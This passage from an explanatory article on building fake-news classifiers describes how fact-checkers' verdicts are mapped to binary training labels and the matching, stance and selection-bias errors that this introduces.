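# Fact-Checkers' Verdicts as Training Labels for Fake-News Classifiers: Mapping, Mismatch and Selection Bias

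## From a published fact-check to a training label

Fact-checking organisations, such as PolitiFact and Snopes in the United States, investigate public statements by politicians, commentators or social media users and rate how accurate each one is. A fake-news classifier is a program that sorts texts into fake and true. Building one requires thousands of example texts already labelled as fake or true, and since the mid-2010s many researchers have taken those labels from fact-checkers' published ratings.

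The fact-checkers were writing for readers. They picked statements that seemed worth checking, usually rated a single claim rather than a whole article, and most used a scale with more than two ratings. A researcher who turns their ratings into training data has to work around these practices, and the workarounds can introduce errors into the classifier that its test scores do not reveal.

### What a fact-checker publishes

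A typical fact-check consists of a claim, an article that sets out the evidence, and a verdict, which is the organisation's rating of the claim. PolitiFact's *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter* describes how its reporters work. They look for claims in transcripts, speeches, press releases, television and social media, and take suggestions from readers. They cannot check every claim, and critics dispute how they choose which ones to check. The reporters then interview people on the record and publish a list of sources with every article so that readers can judge the verdict for themselves.

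The verdict comes from a fixed scale, which PolitiFact calls the Truth-O-Meter. It has six ratings:

| Rating | What it means |
|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but in need of clarification or more information |
| Half True | Partly accurate, but omits important details or takes things out of context |
| Mostly False | Has some truth in it, but ignores critical facts that would change the impression |
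| False | Not accurate |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous as well |

PolitiFact used to call its Mostly False rating "Barely True", with the same definition, and older datasets keep the older name. The six ratings are based on two criteria. From True down to False, the rating falls as a statement omits more or gets more wrong. False and Pants on Fire both mean "not accurate", but journalists choose Pants on Fire when they also find the claim ridiculous.

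The Washington Post's Fact Checker column rated claims on a scale of one to four cartoon Pinocchio heads. According to the Reynolds Journalism Institute's *World of trade-offs*, Michael Dobbs, who proposed the column in 2007, had imagined a nose that grew with the falsehood, but an editor replaced this with the heads. In the column's 2013 guide, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *The Washington Post Fact Checker*, one Pinocchio meant selective telling or exaggeration without outright falsehood. Two meant significant omissions or exaggerations, possibly with no factual error. Three meant significant factual error or obvious contradiction, and four meant "whoppers". A true claim earned a Geppetto check mark.

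The Post also considered a speaker's record, so a politician who kept repeating a debunked figure could receive more Pinocchios. In 2018 the newspaper added a "Bottomless Pinocchio" for claims that had first earned three or four Pinocchios and that the speaker had then repeated at least 20 times. Political Wire's *Bottomless Pinocchios* (2018) noted that 14 of President Trump's statements qualified immediately. The same sentence could therefore receive different ratings at different times, and a classifier given only the sentence would have no information to account for the difference.

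Snopes' ratings do not form a single scale from true to false. *Miscaptioned* applies to a real photograph or video presented with a false account of its origin, context or meaning. *Mixture* covers claims with significant elements of both truth and falsity. Of the two satire ratings, *Labeled Satire* applies where the creator or the wider audience describes the content as satire, and *Originated as Satire* applies mainly where someone has stripped a satirical piece of its markings and posted it elsewhere. None of these ratings has an obvious place in a two-class scheme. Snopes' *Fact Check Ratings* also warns that a rating evaluates the specific wording of the claim printed at the top of the page. "Unemployment doubled under this governor" might be false where "unemployment rose under this governor" is true, and an article about the governor could contain both.

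Fact-checkers themselves do not treat the scale as an exact measurement. Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact and now directs the Reporters' Lab at Duke University, concedes in the Lab's *PolitiFact at 15* (2022) that reducing a complex fact-check to "Half True" is subjective. He defends the practice as a service to people who will not read a thousand words, and points to the research and written method behind each rating. Brooks Jackson, a co-founder of FactCheck.org, thought such systems were inflexible and too subjective. Verdicts can also change. PolitiFact first described the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory leak as a debunked conspiracy theory, and later revised this to "unsupported by evidence and in dispute". A dataset that copied the first verdict will keep it until someone updates the label.

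### ClaimReview

Collecting verdicts used to require a separate program for every fact-checker's website. ClaimReview, a tagging format in use since 2015, removed much of that work. Fact-checkers who use it include a short piece of machine-readable code in the article that lists the claim, its speaker, the date and the verdict. A related format called MediaReview does the same for images and videos.

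Besides being convenient, the tags help prevent software from mistaking a false claim for the fact-checker's finding. A page that debunks a claim has to repeat it, often in the headline, and software that extracts sentences from the page can easily confuse the two. After Google stopped using the tags, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, ran a small survey of how Google displayed the charity's recent work. Full Fact's *Google Search is vandalising the internet* reports that in 10 to 15 per cent of searches, the result suggested that the charity had reached the opposite conclusion. A researcher who scrapes untagged pages runs the same risk.

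For about ten years, Google used the tags to show the claim and its verdict beside search results. In June 2025 it announced that it would phase out this display and six other features, saying that people did not commonly use them, and in September it removed ClaimReview from its reporting tools for website owners (Google, 2025). The change did not affect page rankings or uses of the tags outside Search. Holan and Nyariki (2025), in *Google backs away from search result snippets that address falsehoods*, report that fact-checkers were annoyed that nobody had consulted them, and add that the format is an open standard that other companies can still read.

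Google still provides the data. It planned to keep Fact Check Explorer, its search engine for fact-checks, according to an article from the newsletter Indicator in beSpacific's *Google Ends Support For ClaimReview*. The documentation of Google's *Fact Check Tools API*, online in August 2026, describes an automated interface that gives programmers the same results. Researchers can also use Fact-Check Insights, a downloadable collection of ClaimReview records that the Duke Reporters' Lab launched in December 2023. In *Archiving the content we check*, Full Fact announced in February 2026 that it and the Spanish fact-checker Maldita had taken over a related archive of images and videos, and that Fact-Check Insights also had a new host. Fact-Check Insights remains open to researchers whose online applications are approved. Researchers can therefore still get labels without the search display,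 but its removal gives fact-checkers one less reason to add the tags.

### Training on labels made for something else

Most fake-news classifiers learn from texts labelled fake or true, a method called supervised classification. For each text, the program outputs a number *p* between 0 and 1, its estimated probability that the text is fake. Training adjusts the program's internal parameters to reduce a penalty, commonly −log *p* when the label is fake and −log(1 − *p*) when it is true. This penalty is large when the program confidently contradicts the label. The researcher keeps some labelled texts out of training and uses them afterwards to test the program.

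That penalty depends only on the text and the label, so training pushes the program towards a wrong label just as hard as towards a correct one.

The most direct way to get labels is to pay people to read and judge each text. A distant label is a training label that a researcher takes from a source made for another purpose, without anyone reading the training example to assign it. Suppose PolitiFact rates one sentence from a senator's speech False, and a researcher then labels as fake a 900-word news article that quotes the sentence. No journalist judged that article, which might quote the senator to disagree. The label is less distant when the training text is the rated sentence itself, but PolitiFact still chose the question for its readers and answered it with evidence that the sentence does not contain.

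Researchers accept this because the alternative is expensive. An untrained annotator cannot settle a claim about tax receipts by reading it; someone has to find the figures and telephone the people involved. Glenn Kessler, who wrote the Post's column from 2010, produced more than three thousand fact-checks by his own count, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Glenn Kessler Believes Fact-Checkers Are Getting Easier to Ignore* (2025). He was one of the most productive people in the trade, and this was roughly two hundred a year. Researchers who use published verdicts get this expert work for free.

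Ryan (2024), in *Researchers mine Fact-Check Insights data to explore many facets of misinfo*, put the Duke collection at more than 240,000 claims. Marcin Sawiński, whose team at the Poznań University of Economics and Business is developing a tool to detect false information, told Ryan that collecting so many fact-checks by hand would have been "prohibitively labor-intensive". His team instead put its effort into cleaning and harmonising the records, most of which remain as each organisation submitted them. Another user suggested ways for the lab to reduce duplicates and fill gaps. Other researchers planned to use the verdicts to test how well large language models check facts, rather than for training.

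### Scoring a classifier

Four measures recur in this literature and can be defined with a made-up example. A classifier is tested on 1,000 held-back articles, 100 of which are labelled fake. Prevalence, the share of articles labelled fake, is therefore 10 per cent.

| | Label: fake | Label: true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier output: fake | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Classifier output: true | 20 | 860 | 880 |
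| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all articles on which output and label agree, here (80 + 860) / 1,000, or 94 per cent. A program that called every article true would score 90 per cent without flagging any fakes, so 94 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. Precision is the share of flagged articles that are labelled fake, here 80 of 120, or 67 per cent. Recall is the share of fake-labelled articles that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80 per cent. A classifier that is more cautious about flagging articles usually gains precision and loses recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is 0.73 here and falls towards zero if either precision or recall does. Many papers report macro-F1, the average of the F1 for the fake class and the F1 for the true class. It is higher here, at 0.85, because the true class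 is large and easy to classify.

All of these numbers measure agreement with the labels. Suppose ten of the 860 articles in the lower right cell were in fact fake, and a careless conversion of verdicts had labelled them true. The table and the scores would not change, but the classifier would have caught 80 of 110 fakes, so its actual recall would be 73 per cent rather than 80 per cent.

### From 106 claims to many thousands

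In an early attempt, *Fact Checking* (2014), Andreas Vlachos and Sebastian Riedel assembled 106 claims with verdicts from PolitiFact and from the fact-checking blog of the British broadcaster Channel 4. The collection was large enough to define the task and show what made it hard, but far too small to train a classifier of any complexity.

In 2017 William Yang Wang released LIAR, a set of 12,836 short statements with their PolitiFact ratings, the speaker, the setting and the subject. Wang kept all six ratings as separate classes, and the best model that year chose the right one about 27 per cent of the time, against about 21 per cent for always guessing the most common rating. The poor result is not surprising, because a statement of about eighteen words seldom contains the evidence that decided its rating, and the difference between Half True and Mostly True is small even to people who have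 that evidence.

Relying on PolitiFact alone also ties a dataset to American politics and to one newsroom's habits, so later collections drew on many fact-checkers. MultiFC, which Isabelle Augenstein and colleagues published in 2019, took claims from 26 English-language sites. More recent datasets have added languages and images. The *Global Claims Dataset* (2025) contains claims in various languages from different fact-checking websites, and the *M4FC dataset* (2026) covers 4,982 images that members of the International Fact-Checking Network, the field's main professional association, had examined. The drawback of using more fact-checking organisations is that each one brings its own rating scale.

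### The supply of verdicts in 2026

The Duke Reporters' Lab has counted the world's fact-checking projects since 2014. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) reports 437 active projects on 1 June, in 116 countries and 70 languages, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. During 2025, only 10 projects opened and more than 30 stopped publishing, the first time in the lab's records that closures outnumbered openings three to one.

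Two of the losses matter particularly for training data. Kessler took a buyout in July 2025, and the Post then abandoned the Fact Checker after almost twenty years, which ended its Pinocchio ratings. In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme, which had paid professionals to rule on posts on Facebook and Instagram. Nearly 160 projects worldwide, about a third of the total, were then taking part in Meta's programme. In a survey by the International Fact-Checking Network, participants said that Meta had supplied about 45 per cent of their income in 2024. The programme also influenced what American fact-checkers examined, since Facebook flagged doubtful posts for PolitiFact. Without it, new American verdicts may again cover more politicians' statements and fewer viral posts.

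Fact-checkers tagged slightly fewer articles with ClaimReview in the first five months of 2025 (about 38,000) than in the same months of 2024 (about 40,500). Some of the newcomers publish in a form that suits classifiers unusually well. Local newsrooms in the American Gigafact project write "fact briefs" that answer a factual question with yes or no, so there is no rating scale to reduce to two labels. But three-quarters of the organisations in a more recent survey by the Network called themselves financially vulnerable or in crisis, and Ryan reports that more than a third cut staff in 2025. Researchers who need labels for current events therefore can't count on a steady supply.

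### The steps from verdict to classifier

Whichever collection a researcher starts from, the work runs through much the same sequence, and each step can add its own error.

1. Fact-checkers choose claims and publish verdicts. The claims or articles they examined form the checked set, which is a small part of everything people published and not a random one.
2. The researcher attaches each verdict to a text. A claim-level label belongs to one statement and an article-level label to a whole article. Some researchers use site-level labels, which give every article from an outlet the same class. A label can be right for the statement and wrong for the article around it.
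3. The researcher applies a mapping, the rule that turns verdicts into the classes fake and true. Half True, Mixture and Labeled Satire have to go somewhere, or out of the dataset.
4. Fact-checkers concentrate on doubtful claims, so the researcher often has to find true examples elsewhere, for instance in mainstream newspapers. This invites shortcuts, features that predict the label in the dataset but have no bearing on whether a text is true, such as a newspaper's house style.
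5. The researcher trains the classifier and scores it on held-back examples. Those examples usually come from the same source, with the same label noise (the share of labels that are wrong for the target class), so the test can reward the classifier for repeating a mistake.
6. Somebody runs the classifier on material that no fact-checker selected. If that material differs systematically from the checked set, the result is selection bias, and the precision and recall from the test may no longer hold.

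## Attaching a verdict to the text the classifier reads

The one-sentence claim a fact-checker rates may look nothing like the text a classifier reads. Peng, Moro and colleagues (2025) ran a contest in matching social media posts to earlier fact-checks, and they give a German example in *SemEval-2025 Task 7*. Somebody joked in a post about people who believe in elections and argued that a turnout below 50 per cent would invalidate a supposed "occupier statute". The fact-checker's version of the claim was "Germany is an occupied country", a sentence that appears nowhere in the post. A reader who knows the conspiracy theory will see the connection, but a researcher labelling thousands of posts needs a procedure for finding it.

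Ideally, an article-level label comes from someone who has assessed the whole article. BuzzFeed's journalists did this for news stories that nine Facebook pages shared around the 2016 American election. Torabi Asr and Taboada (2018), in *The Data Challenge in Misinformation Detection*, retrieved the text of 1,380 of these stories. The journalists had rated 1,090 as mostly true, 170 as a mixture of true and false, 64 as mostly false, and 56 as having no factual content. Few such collections exist, so researchers usually apply a claim's verdict to a page where the claim seems to appear.

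### Using the claim text alone

A researcher can avoid that extension by training on the claim sentence itself, as Wang did with LIAR. The verdict then cannot be attached to the wrong page, and every fact-check provides a training example. MultiClaim, the collection behind the matching contest, for example, contains 205,751 claims from 142 organisations but only 28,092 posts.

Attaching a verdict to a claim alone leaves out the claim's context. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) brought together 75 datasets and examined the 36 that consist of statements or claims. Examples that were too ambiguous to assess, or impossible to assess for some other reason, were a severe problem in most datasets. For example, readers can't judge "The bill will cost twice as much" without knowing which bill it refers to, and the fact-check that identified the bill is not part of the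 training text.

Fact-checkers also often word the claims themselves. One Indonesian record in MultiClaim describes syringes "in a video that claims" to show preparations for vaccinating world leaders. People spreading the rumour would be unlikely to use that phrase, but a classifier could learn to treat it as a sign of falsehood. Researchers sometimes edit claims further. In *Categorising Fine-to-Coarse Grained Misinformation*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2021) removed the speakers from claims about COVID-19 before using them as search queries. A claim that a Nobel-winning Japanese doctor had called the virus man-made became the claim that it was man-made. This is reasonable for searching but would be risky in a training text, because a fact-checker may rate a quotation false if the person never said it, whether or not its content is true.

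### Following links from the fact-check

Snopes articles link to the places where a claim circulated, so a program can follow the links and save the text. Torabi Asr and Taboada did this for the whole Snopes archive and obtained about 4,000 rows, each with a claim, a verdict and a news article. The collection became part of MisInfoText, a public repository that they describe in *Big Data and quality data for fake news and misinformation detection* (2019).

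Snopes also links to background material, and the program could not distinguish those links from links to articles that spread the claim. Torabi Asr and Taboada had annotators read 312 randomly chosen rows. Only 145 of the articles, or 46 per cent, spread the claim. Another 125 gave context, 38 were irrelevant or garbled, one argued against the claim and three were unclear. In a dataset built from Emergent, a site that tracked rumours, a similar proportion of articles supported the claim under discussion (1,238 of 2,595).

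Mislabelling is probably worst in the fake class. Of the 51 sampled articles with a False verdict, 21 were sources of the claim and 19 were context. Fact-checkers tend to link to background pages they trust, so automatic labelling turns some of their evidence into examples of fake news. A background page attached to a True verdict is more likely to be labelled correctly anyway.

Links also stop working. When Torabi Asr and Taboada tried to download the stories on BuzzFeed's list of the 50 biggest fake stories of 2017, only 33 were still online. Fake-news publishers often shut down after being exposed, so the stories that remain online may not be typical.

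Links are much more reliable when a fact-checker has explicitly marked them as leading to the post being checked. Peng and colleagues used only such links, which they took from ClaimReview tags or from the warnings that Facebook and Instagram put on flagged posts. Three of the researchers read 100 of the resulting pairs of claims and posts and found no wrong matches, although about 15 per cent of the matches depended on an image or video that a text classifier would not see. This method yields few posts, about one for every seven claims in the collection, and Meta's withdrawal from American fact-checking has ended one source of the warnings. Ordinary links to tweets still need a human check. For *That is a Known Lie* (2020), researchers collected tweets from Snopes articles and had to remove some that made a different claim or none, leaving 1,000.

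### Searching the web for the headline

FakeNewsNet, one of the most widely used datasets in the field, relies partly on search engines. To build it, Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues (2018) started with PolitiFact, which gives the address of the page it checked. If the page had disappeared, their program looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, or searched Google and took the article that seemed most closely related. This produced 432 fake and 624 true articles, of which 948 had text.

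Their other source was GossipCop, a website that rated celebrity stories from 0 to 10. It did not explicitly give the address of the original story, so the researchers had to search for it by headline. GossipCop's headlines stated the correction rather than the rumour, so the program rewrote them before searching. For example, it kept the names and the quoted phrase from "Jennifer Aniston, Brad Pitt NOT 'Just Married' Despite Report" and searched for "Jennifer Aniston Brad Pitt Just Married". If a headline had no quotation, the program deleted negative words, using a sentiment dictionary and a hand-compiled list.

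The method is fast and works where fact-checkers supply no links. It yielded 5,323 fake entertainment stories, about twelve times as many fakes as PolitiFact provided. The true stories came from another website. But the method relies on Google ranking the right page highly, which its rankings were not designed to do. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, point out that even a search for the exact title and source may favour other sites. They found "a few" mismatched pairs in FakeNewsNet but did not estimate the total.

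### Matching texts by similarity

The most scalable procedure matches posts to claims by meaning, without using links or headlines. A language model converts each claim and post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings *u* and *v* is cosine similarity, *u·v* / (‖*u*‖‖*v*‖), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated. The researcher picks a similarity threshold and labels each post that scores above it with the verdict on the matching claim.

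A lower similarity threshold gives more examples but also more wrong ones. At about 0.75, for instance, *MuMiN* (Nielsen and McConville, 2022) matched a claim about a photograph supposedly showing Aung San Suu Kyi's arrest to an ordinary news report that Myanmar's army had detained her. The two texts share a subject, which is enough for a high similarity score.

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, measured the problem on a larger scale. They took posts in 20 languages, used embeddings to retrieve the most similar fact-checked claims, and had six annotators read 16,000 of the pairs. Only 16 per cent were relevant, meaning the post implied the claim and the fact-check could help to verify it. The figure was above 30 per cent in English and a few other languages. The share would be higher for someone who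 kept only the closest match, because they drew on the top ten claims within a language and the top hundred across languages.

The winning system in Peng and colleagues' competition succeeded 96 per cent of the time within one language and 86 per cent across languages, where success meant that a correct claim appeared somewhere among ten suggestions. That is useful to a fact-checker, who can read all ten, but a program that attaches a single verdict must rank the right claim first. It must also be able to reject every candidate when nobody has checked the post's claim.

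A language model can do some of this filtering. Vykopal and colleagues asked seven models whether each retrieved claim was relevant, and the best reached a macro-F1 above 80 per cent. Models have become much stronger since then, so a filter built today would probably make fewer mistakes.

### One fact-check, four training texts

Shu and colleagues' paper includes another GossipCop headline, "Jennifer Aniston NOT Wearing Brad Pitts Engagement Ring, Despite Report". Suppose a researcher counts the rumour as fake. The table shows what happens to this label in each procedure. The headline and the search query are real, and the other texts are invented to illustrate what could happen.

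| Procedure | Text that receives the label "fake" | Does the label fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | "Jennifer Aniston is wearing Brad Pitt's engagement ring" | Yes, but the classifier gets one sentence and none of the original story |
| Links | Every page linked from the fact-check, such as the original report and an interview with Aniston | Only for the report |
| Headline search | The top result for "Jennifer Aniston Wearing Brad Pitts Engagement Ring", which could be the report, another site's denial or an old article about the couple's real engagement | Only if the report ranks first |
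| Similarity | Posts such as "Jen has Brad's ring on again!" and "No, Jen is not wearing Brad's ring" | Only for the first post |

A careful researcher could discard the wrong texts by hand in every row. With thousands of fact-checks, hardly anyone does.

### Three errors

**The retrieved page is not the one checked.** FakeNewsNet contains an article headed "NYC terror attack: Celebrities react on social media", whose label Zhou and colleagues give as "unreliable". The article describes messages of support after a truck driver killed eight people on a Manhattan cycle path, and it shows the tweet behind each celebrity's reaction. Nothing in it supports the label. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the search step returned the wrong page, which seems the most likely explanation. GossipCop might have debunked a rumour about one celebrity's response, and Google might then have returned this general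 round-up instead. A classifier trained on this pair would learn to treat factual reporting on a terrorist attack as a sign of fake news.

**The text reports or refutes the claim.** A debunking uses much the same words as the rumour, so both keyword searches and embeddings tend to find it. Jiang and colleagues used 90 false claims about COVID-19 to search an archive of 182 million tweets, reranked the results by similarity and kept the top 20 for each claim. Annotators then sorted 1,722 of these tweets:

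| What the tweet did | Tweets |
|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 522 |
| Made a similar false claim | 175 |
| Refuted the claim | 194 |
| Refuted a similar claim | 56 |
| Asked a question about the claim | 115 |
| Commented on the claim | 99 |
| Discussed the topic in some other way | 362 |
| Had nothing to do with the claim | 199 |

If every tweet had inherited the label "fake", the label would have been correct for at most 697 of them, or 40 per cent, even counting the similar falsehoods. The mislabelled tweets would have included 250 written to correct misinformation.

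The remedy is to record the text's stance before transferring the label. For *ArCOV19-Rumors* (2020), a dataset of Arabic tweets, one of the researchers read every tweet that seemed relevant to a claim. One false claim was that China's president had visited a mosque and asked Muslims to pray for an end to the pandemic. A tweet repeating this got the claim's label, and a tweet denying it would get the opposite label. Tweets that only gave an opinion or advice got neither. The rule works well for claims that are plainly true or false, but it has no label for a tweet that denies a Half True claim, because Half True has no opposite. It can also fail when a tweet correctly denies one rumour and then repeats another.

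**One false sentence can get a whole article labelled fake.** In *WSDMS*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2023) discuss an article claiming that NASA would pay people 100,000 dollars to stay in bed for 60 days. They marked two of its sentences as misinforming, one of which gave the wrong payment and duration. Articles in the datasets they used averaged 27 to 30 sentences. An article-level label applies to every sentence in the article, so the classifier also receives the accurate ones as examples of fake news.

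One could accept this and define a fake article as any article with at least one false sentence. That definition is strict, since a single wrong date would make an article fake, and it also turns a small error rate per sentence into a large one per article. If a program wrongly flags 2 per cent of accurate sentences, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45 per cent, chance of flagging at least one sentence in an accurate 30-sentence article. Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the rule with an average of the sentence scores, using weights that depend on how closely each sentence relates to the headline.

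Their results also suggest that an article-level label gives little information about individual sentences. On PolitiFact articles, the program reached an F1 of 0.94 for whole articles but only 0.66 for their sentences, even though it also used Twitter discussions of each story.

### Measuring the error

A researcher can estimate how often the matching has failed by checking a random sample of pairs. At least two people read each text beside the claim, preferably without seeing the verdict, and record whether the text asserts the claim, denies it, reports it neutrally, gives background or is unrelated to it. If a share *p* of *n* sampled pairs is correct, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the 145 correct articles among Torabi Asr and Taboada's 312, this gives 46 per cent, plus or minus 5.5 points. The formula doesn't work when the sample contains no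 errors. A common rule of thumb then puts the upper limit on the error rate at 3/*n*, so the 100 flawless pairs from MultiClaim are compatible with an error rate of up to 3 per cent.

The margin covers only sampling error. Torabi Asr and Taboada's first two annotators chose different categories for 146 of the 312 articles. In 71 of these cases, the first annotator classed the article as background and the second classed it as a source of the claim. A third annotator made the final decision. The 46 per cent therefore depends a good deal on one person's idea of what counts as a source, and a researcher repeating the exercise should write down that definition first.

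A simple random sample is also inefficient when most pairs are obviously wrong. For *CrowdChecked*, Hardalov, Chernyavskiy and colleagues (2022) collected 332,660 pairs from Twitter conversations in which someone had posted a link to Snopes. They divided the pairs into ten bands by how many words the tweet shared with the Snopes headline and subtitle, and three annotators read 15 examples from each band. The table gives the results for tweets that people replied to with the link, with the top six bands combined.

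| Word overlap (0 to 1) | Share of all pairs | Correct in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 62.6% | 6% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 19.0% | 36% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 10.2% | 47% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 4.2% | 76% |
| 0.4 and above | 4.0% | 92% |

Weighting each band's accuracy by its share of the pairs gives an overall estimate of about 22 per cent correct. This is rough because the lowest band contains most of the pairs and the annotators read few of them. One more correct example there would have raised the estimate by about four percentage points. Anyone copying the design would get a more precise estimate by reading more pairs from the largest bands.

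The table also shows that keeping only pairs with an overlap of 0.4 or more would make the dataset 92 per cent correct but discard about five-sixths of the correct pairs. The remaining tweets would be worded much like Snopes' own summary. The threshold would remove posts like the German one about the occupier statute, leaving few such examples to train a classifier on.

A text can be correctly matched to a claim and still get the wrong label. The NASA article was the source of its claim, but most of its sentences may have been accurate. An unrelated page may also happen to deserve the label it received. To estimate label noise as well as matching errors, the readers have to judge whether each text belongs in the fake or the true class. For a claim rated Half True, that judgment depends on where the researcher has drawn the line between the two.

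## Reducing a rating scale to fake and true

Readers often ask Snopes why it does not simply rate claims true or false, and Snopes answers that a one-word assessment of a nuanced topic can mislead. Researchers who train a two-class classifier have to reduce the ratings to two labels anyway. Papers usually cover the choice of mapping in a sentence or two, although it can matter a great deal. When applied to LIAR, Wang's set of PolitiFact statements, the mappings researchers have used label anywhere from 28 to 65 per cent of the statements as fake.

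### What the label is supposed to mean

Murayama (2021), in *Dataset of Fake News Detection and Fact Verification*, surveyed 118 datasets and distinguished two definitions of fake news. The broad one covers any false news. The narrow one, which most researchers use, covers only articles that are "intentionally and verifiably false". Murayama doubts that most of these researchers follow it completely, because they take their labels from fact-checkers, who seldom rule on what the author intended.

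*Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) includes an example from the LIAR dataset that shows the difficulty. Nancy Pelosi said on television that under the health care law everybody would have lower rates, better care and better access. PolitiFact rated this False, partly because a study her staff cited suggested that some people would pay more. Pelosi might have been exaggerating, or she might have meant to mislead. PolitiFact did not have to decide which, but a two-class dataset will label the statement fake either way.

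The broad definition does not fit the verdicts either, because PolitiFact's middle ratings also penalise omissions, so a statement can be rated Half True even if every word is accurate. A two-class label made from these verdicts therefore shows roughly whether a fact-checker objected strongly enough for the statement to count as fake, and the mapping sets that threshold.

Satire is false on purpose but not meant to deceive, so it counts as fake news under the broad definition but not the narrow one. More than 115,000 social media users shared a story that newly elected Republican senators had pledged to abolish food stamps, which came from a website that called itself satirical, though not prominently. PolitiFact rated the claim Pants on Fire, and in LIAR it counts as fake under any of the usual mappings. If the verdict had been "Satire", Nielsen and McConville would have left the claim out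 of MuMiN, their dataset of fact-checked claims and matching tweets.

Researchers sometimes reduce a rating scale in a way that conflicts with their stated target. *A Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Online Fake News Detection* (2019) set out to separate real news from hoaxes, propaganda, satire and misleading news, but it counted Half True as true, which put many misleading statements in the real class.

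Chuai, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, counted Snopes' Miscaptioned rating as false, which is reasonable if the training text is the false caption. In MuMiN, whether such a claim is labelled misinformation depends on how the fact-checker phrased the verdict. One verdict reads "This video filmed in Equatorial Guinea shows a student attacking one of his teachers". The fact-checker was probably correcting a false account of the footage, but the sentence contains no word such as "false", and the program that sorted MuMiN's verdicts put it among those to discard. If the fact-checker had written "Misleading" instead, the claim would have been labelled misinformation.

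Ratings of quotations create a similar problem. Correct Attribution means that the person really said the words. The mappings in Chuai and colleagues and in MuMiN both treat this rating as true. If a senator did say that the earth is flat, a classifier may receive a text containing "the earth is flat" with the label true.

Scams come closest to the narrow definition because somebody clearly intends to deceive. Chuai and colleagues counted Snopes' Scam rating as false, but whether this is right depends on how the claim is worded. It is right for "This supermarket is giving away vouchers". If the claim were "Criminals are using fake vouchers to collect bank details", a Scam rating would confirm it, and the mapping would label an accurate warning as fake news.

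Unproven claims do not fit naturally into either class. TruthOrFiction.com, for example, has used the ratings "unproven" and "disputed" alongside "truth" and "fiction". Such claims can be common. *DeClarE* (Popat, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2018) used a 2017 collection of 272 Twitter rumours for testing, and 95 of them were unverified. Calling them fake would treat missing evidence as evidence of falsehood. Removing them is safer, but it leaves the classifier without examples of the sort of claim that circulates in the first hours after an event.

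### Where researchers have drawn the line

Most two-class work on LIAR splits the scale in the middle. Pants on Fire, False and Barely True become fake, and Half True, Mostly True and True become true. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues, 2023) calls this the most typical choice, and *TRUST Agents* (Gaddam, Bulusu Venkata and colleagues, 2026) still used it. Popat and colleagues applied the same split to 3,568 claims they collected from PolitiFact. According to Nielsen and McConville, Popat's team had ignored verdicts of partial truth in earlier work.

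Chuai and colleagues, like Nielsen and McConville, put the cut one step higher and counted Half True as false. *Experiments with truth using Machine Learning* (2024) put it one step lower. The paper sorts LIAR into "true", "false" and "pants-fire", and reports 9,237 true statements, which is only possible if Barely True counts as true. The rating's name may be the reason, since the paper describes the true class as consisting of "all true labels". Anyone sorting by the rating's newer name, Mostly False, would have counted its 2,103 statements as false.

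| Work | Source of verdicts | Half True or Mixture | Other decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelrine and colleagues; Gaddam and colleagues; *A Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Online Fake News Detection* | PolitiFact, through LIAR | True | Barely True is fake |
| Popat and colleagues | PolitiFact | True | Mostly False is fake |
| Popat's earlier work, as Nielsen and McConville describe it | Fact-checking websites | Left out | |
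| Chuai and colleagues | PolitiFact and Snopes | False | Miscaptioned, Misattributed and Scam are false; Correct Attribution is true |
| Nielsen and McConville | 115 organisations | Misinformation | Satire and inconclusive verdicts left out |
| *Experiments with truth using Machine Learning* | PolitiFact, through LIAR | True | Barely True is also true; Pants on Fire is a separate class |

LIAR also contains an earlier mapping. Besides rating statements, PolitiFact rates whether politicians have changed their position on an issue, as a Full Flop, Half Flip or No Flip. Wang regarded these as duplicate labels and merged them into False, Half True and True. But a politician who changes position has not necessarily said anything false. Pelrine and colleagues also found entries in LIAR's test set, such as "On redistricting" and "On banning earmarks", that contain no claim and so cannot be labelled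 correctly under any mapping. These entries are probably headings from the position ratings.

### The case for each choice

Counting Half True as true splits the six-point scale evenly, makes results comparable with most earlier work on LIAR, and leaves the two classes fairly close in size. It also suits a program that hides or removes posts automatically, because people could reasonably complain if their partly accurate statements disappeared. The drawback is that the true class then includes many statements that PolitiFact criticised. In LIAR, 37 per cent of the true class is rated Half True.

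Nielsen and McConville justify the opposite choice by arguing that a statement with a significant amount of false information is misleading. This argument works well for a verdict such as "half false" but is less convincing for PolitiFact's Half True, since the statement may contain no false information and only leave something out. Chuai and colleagues justify the same choice mainly by citing earlier research that treated mixed verdicts as false.

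A better reason for counting half-truths as fake is that, if the program passes doubtful statements to a human reviewer, the reviewer would probably like to see one that takes a statistic out of context. Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing contingency in algorithmic (mis)information classification*, point out that fully automatic moderation needs high precision, while human moderators can correct false alarms and may prefer higher recall. Whether humans review the program's output could also decide how to label Half True.

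Leaving out Half True gives the cleanest labels, because few people would object to either class. However, it removes LIAR's largest category, which makes up a fifth of the dataset. It also makes the test easier than real use. Politicians will go on making half-true statements, and the classifier will have to call each one fake or true without having been tested on any.

### Counting LIAR several ways

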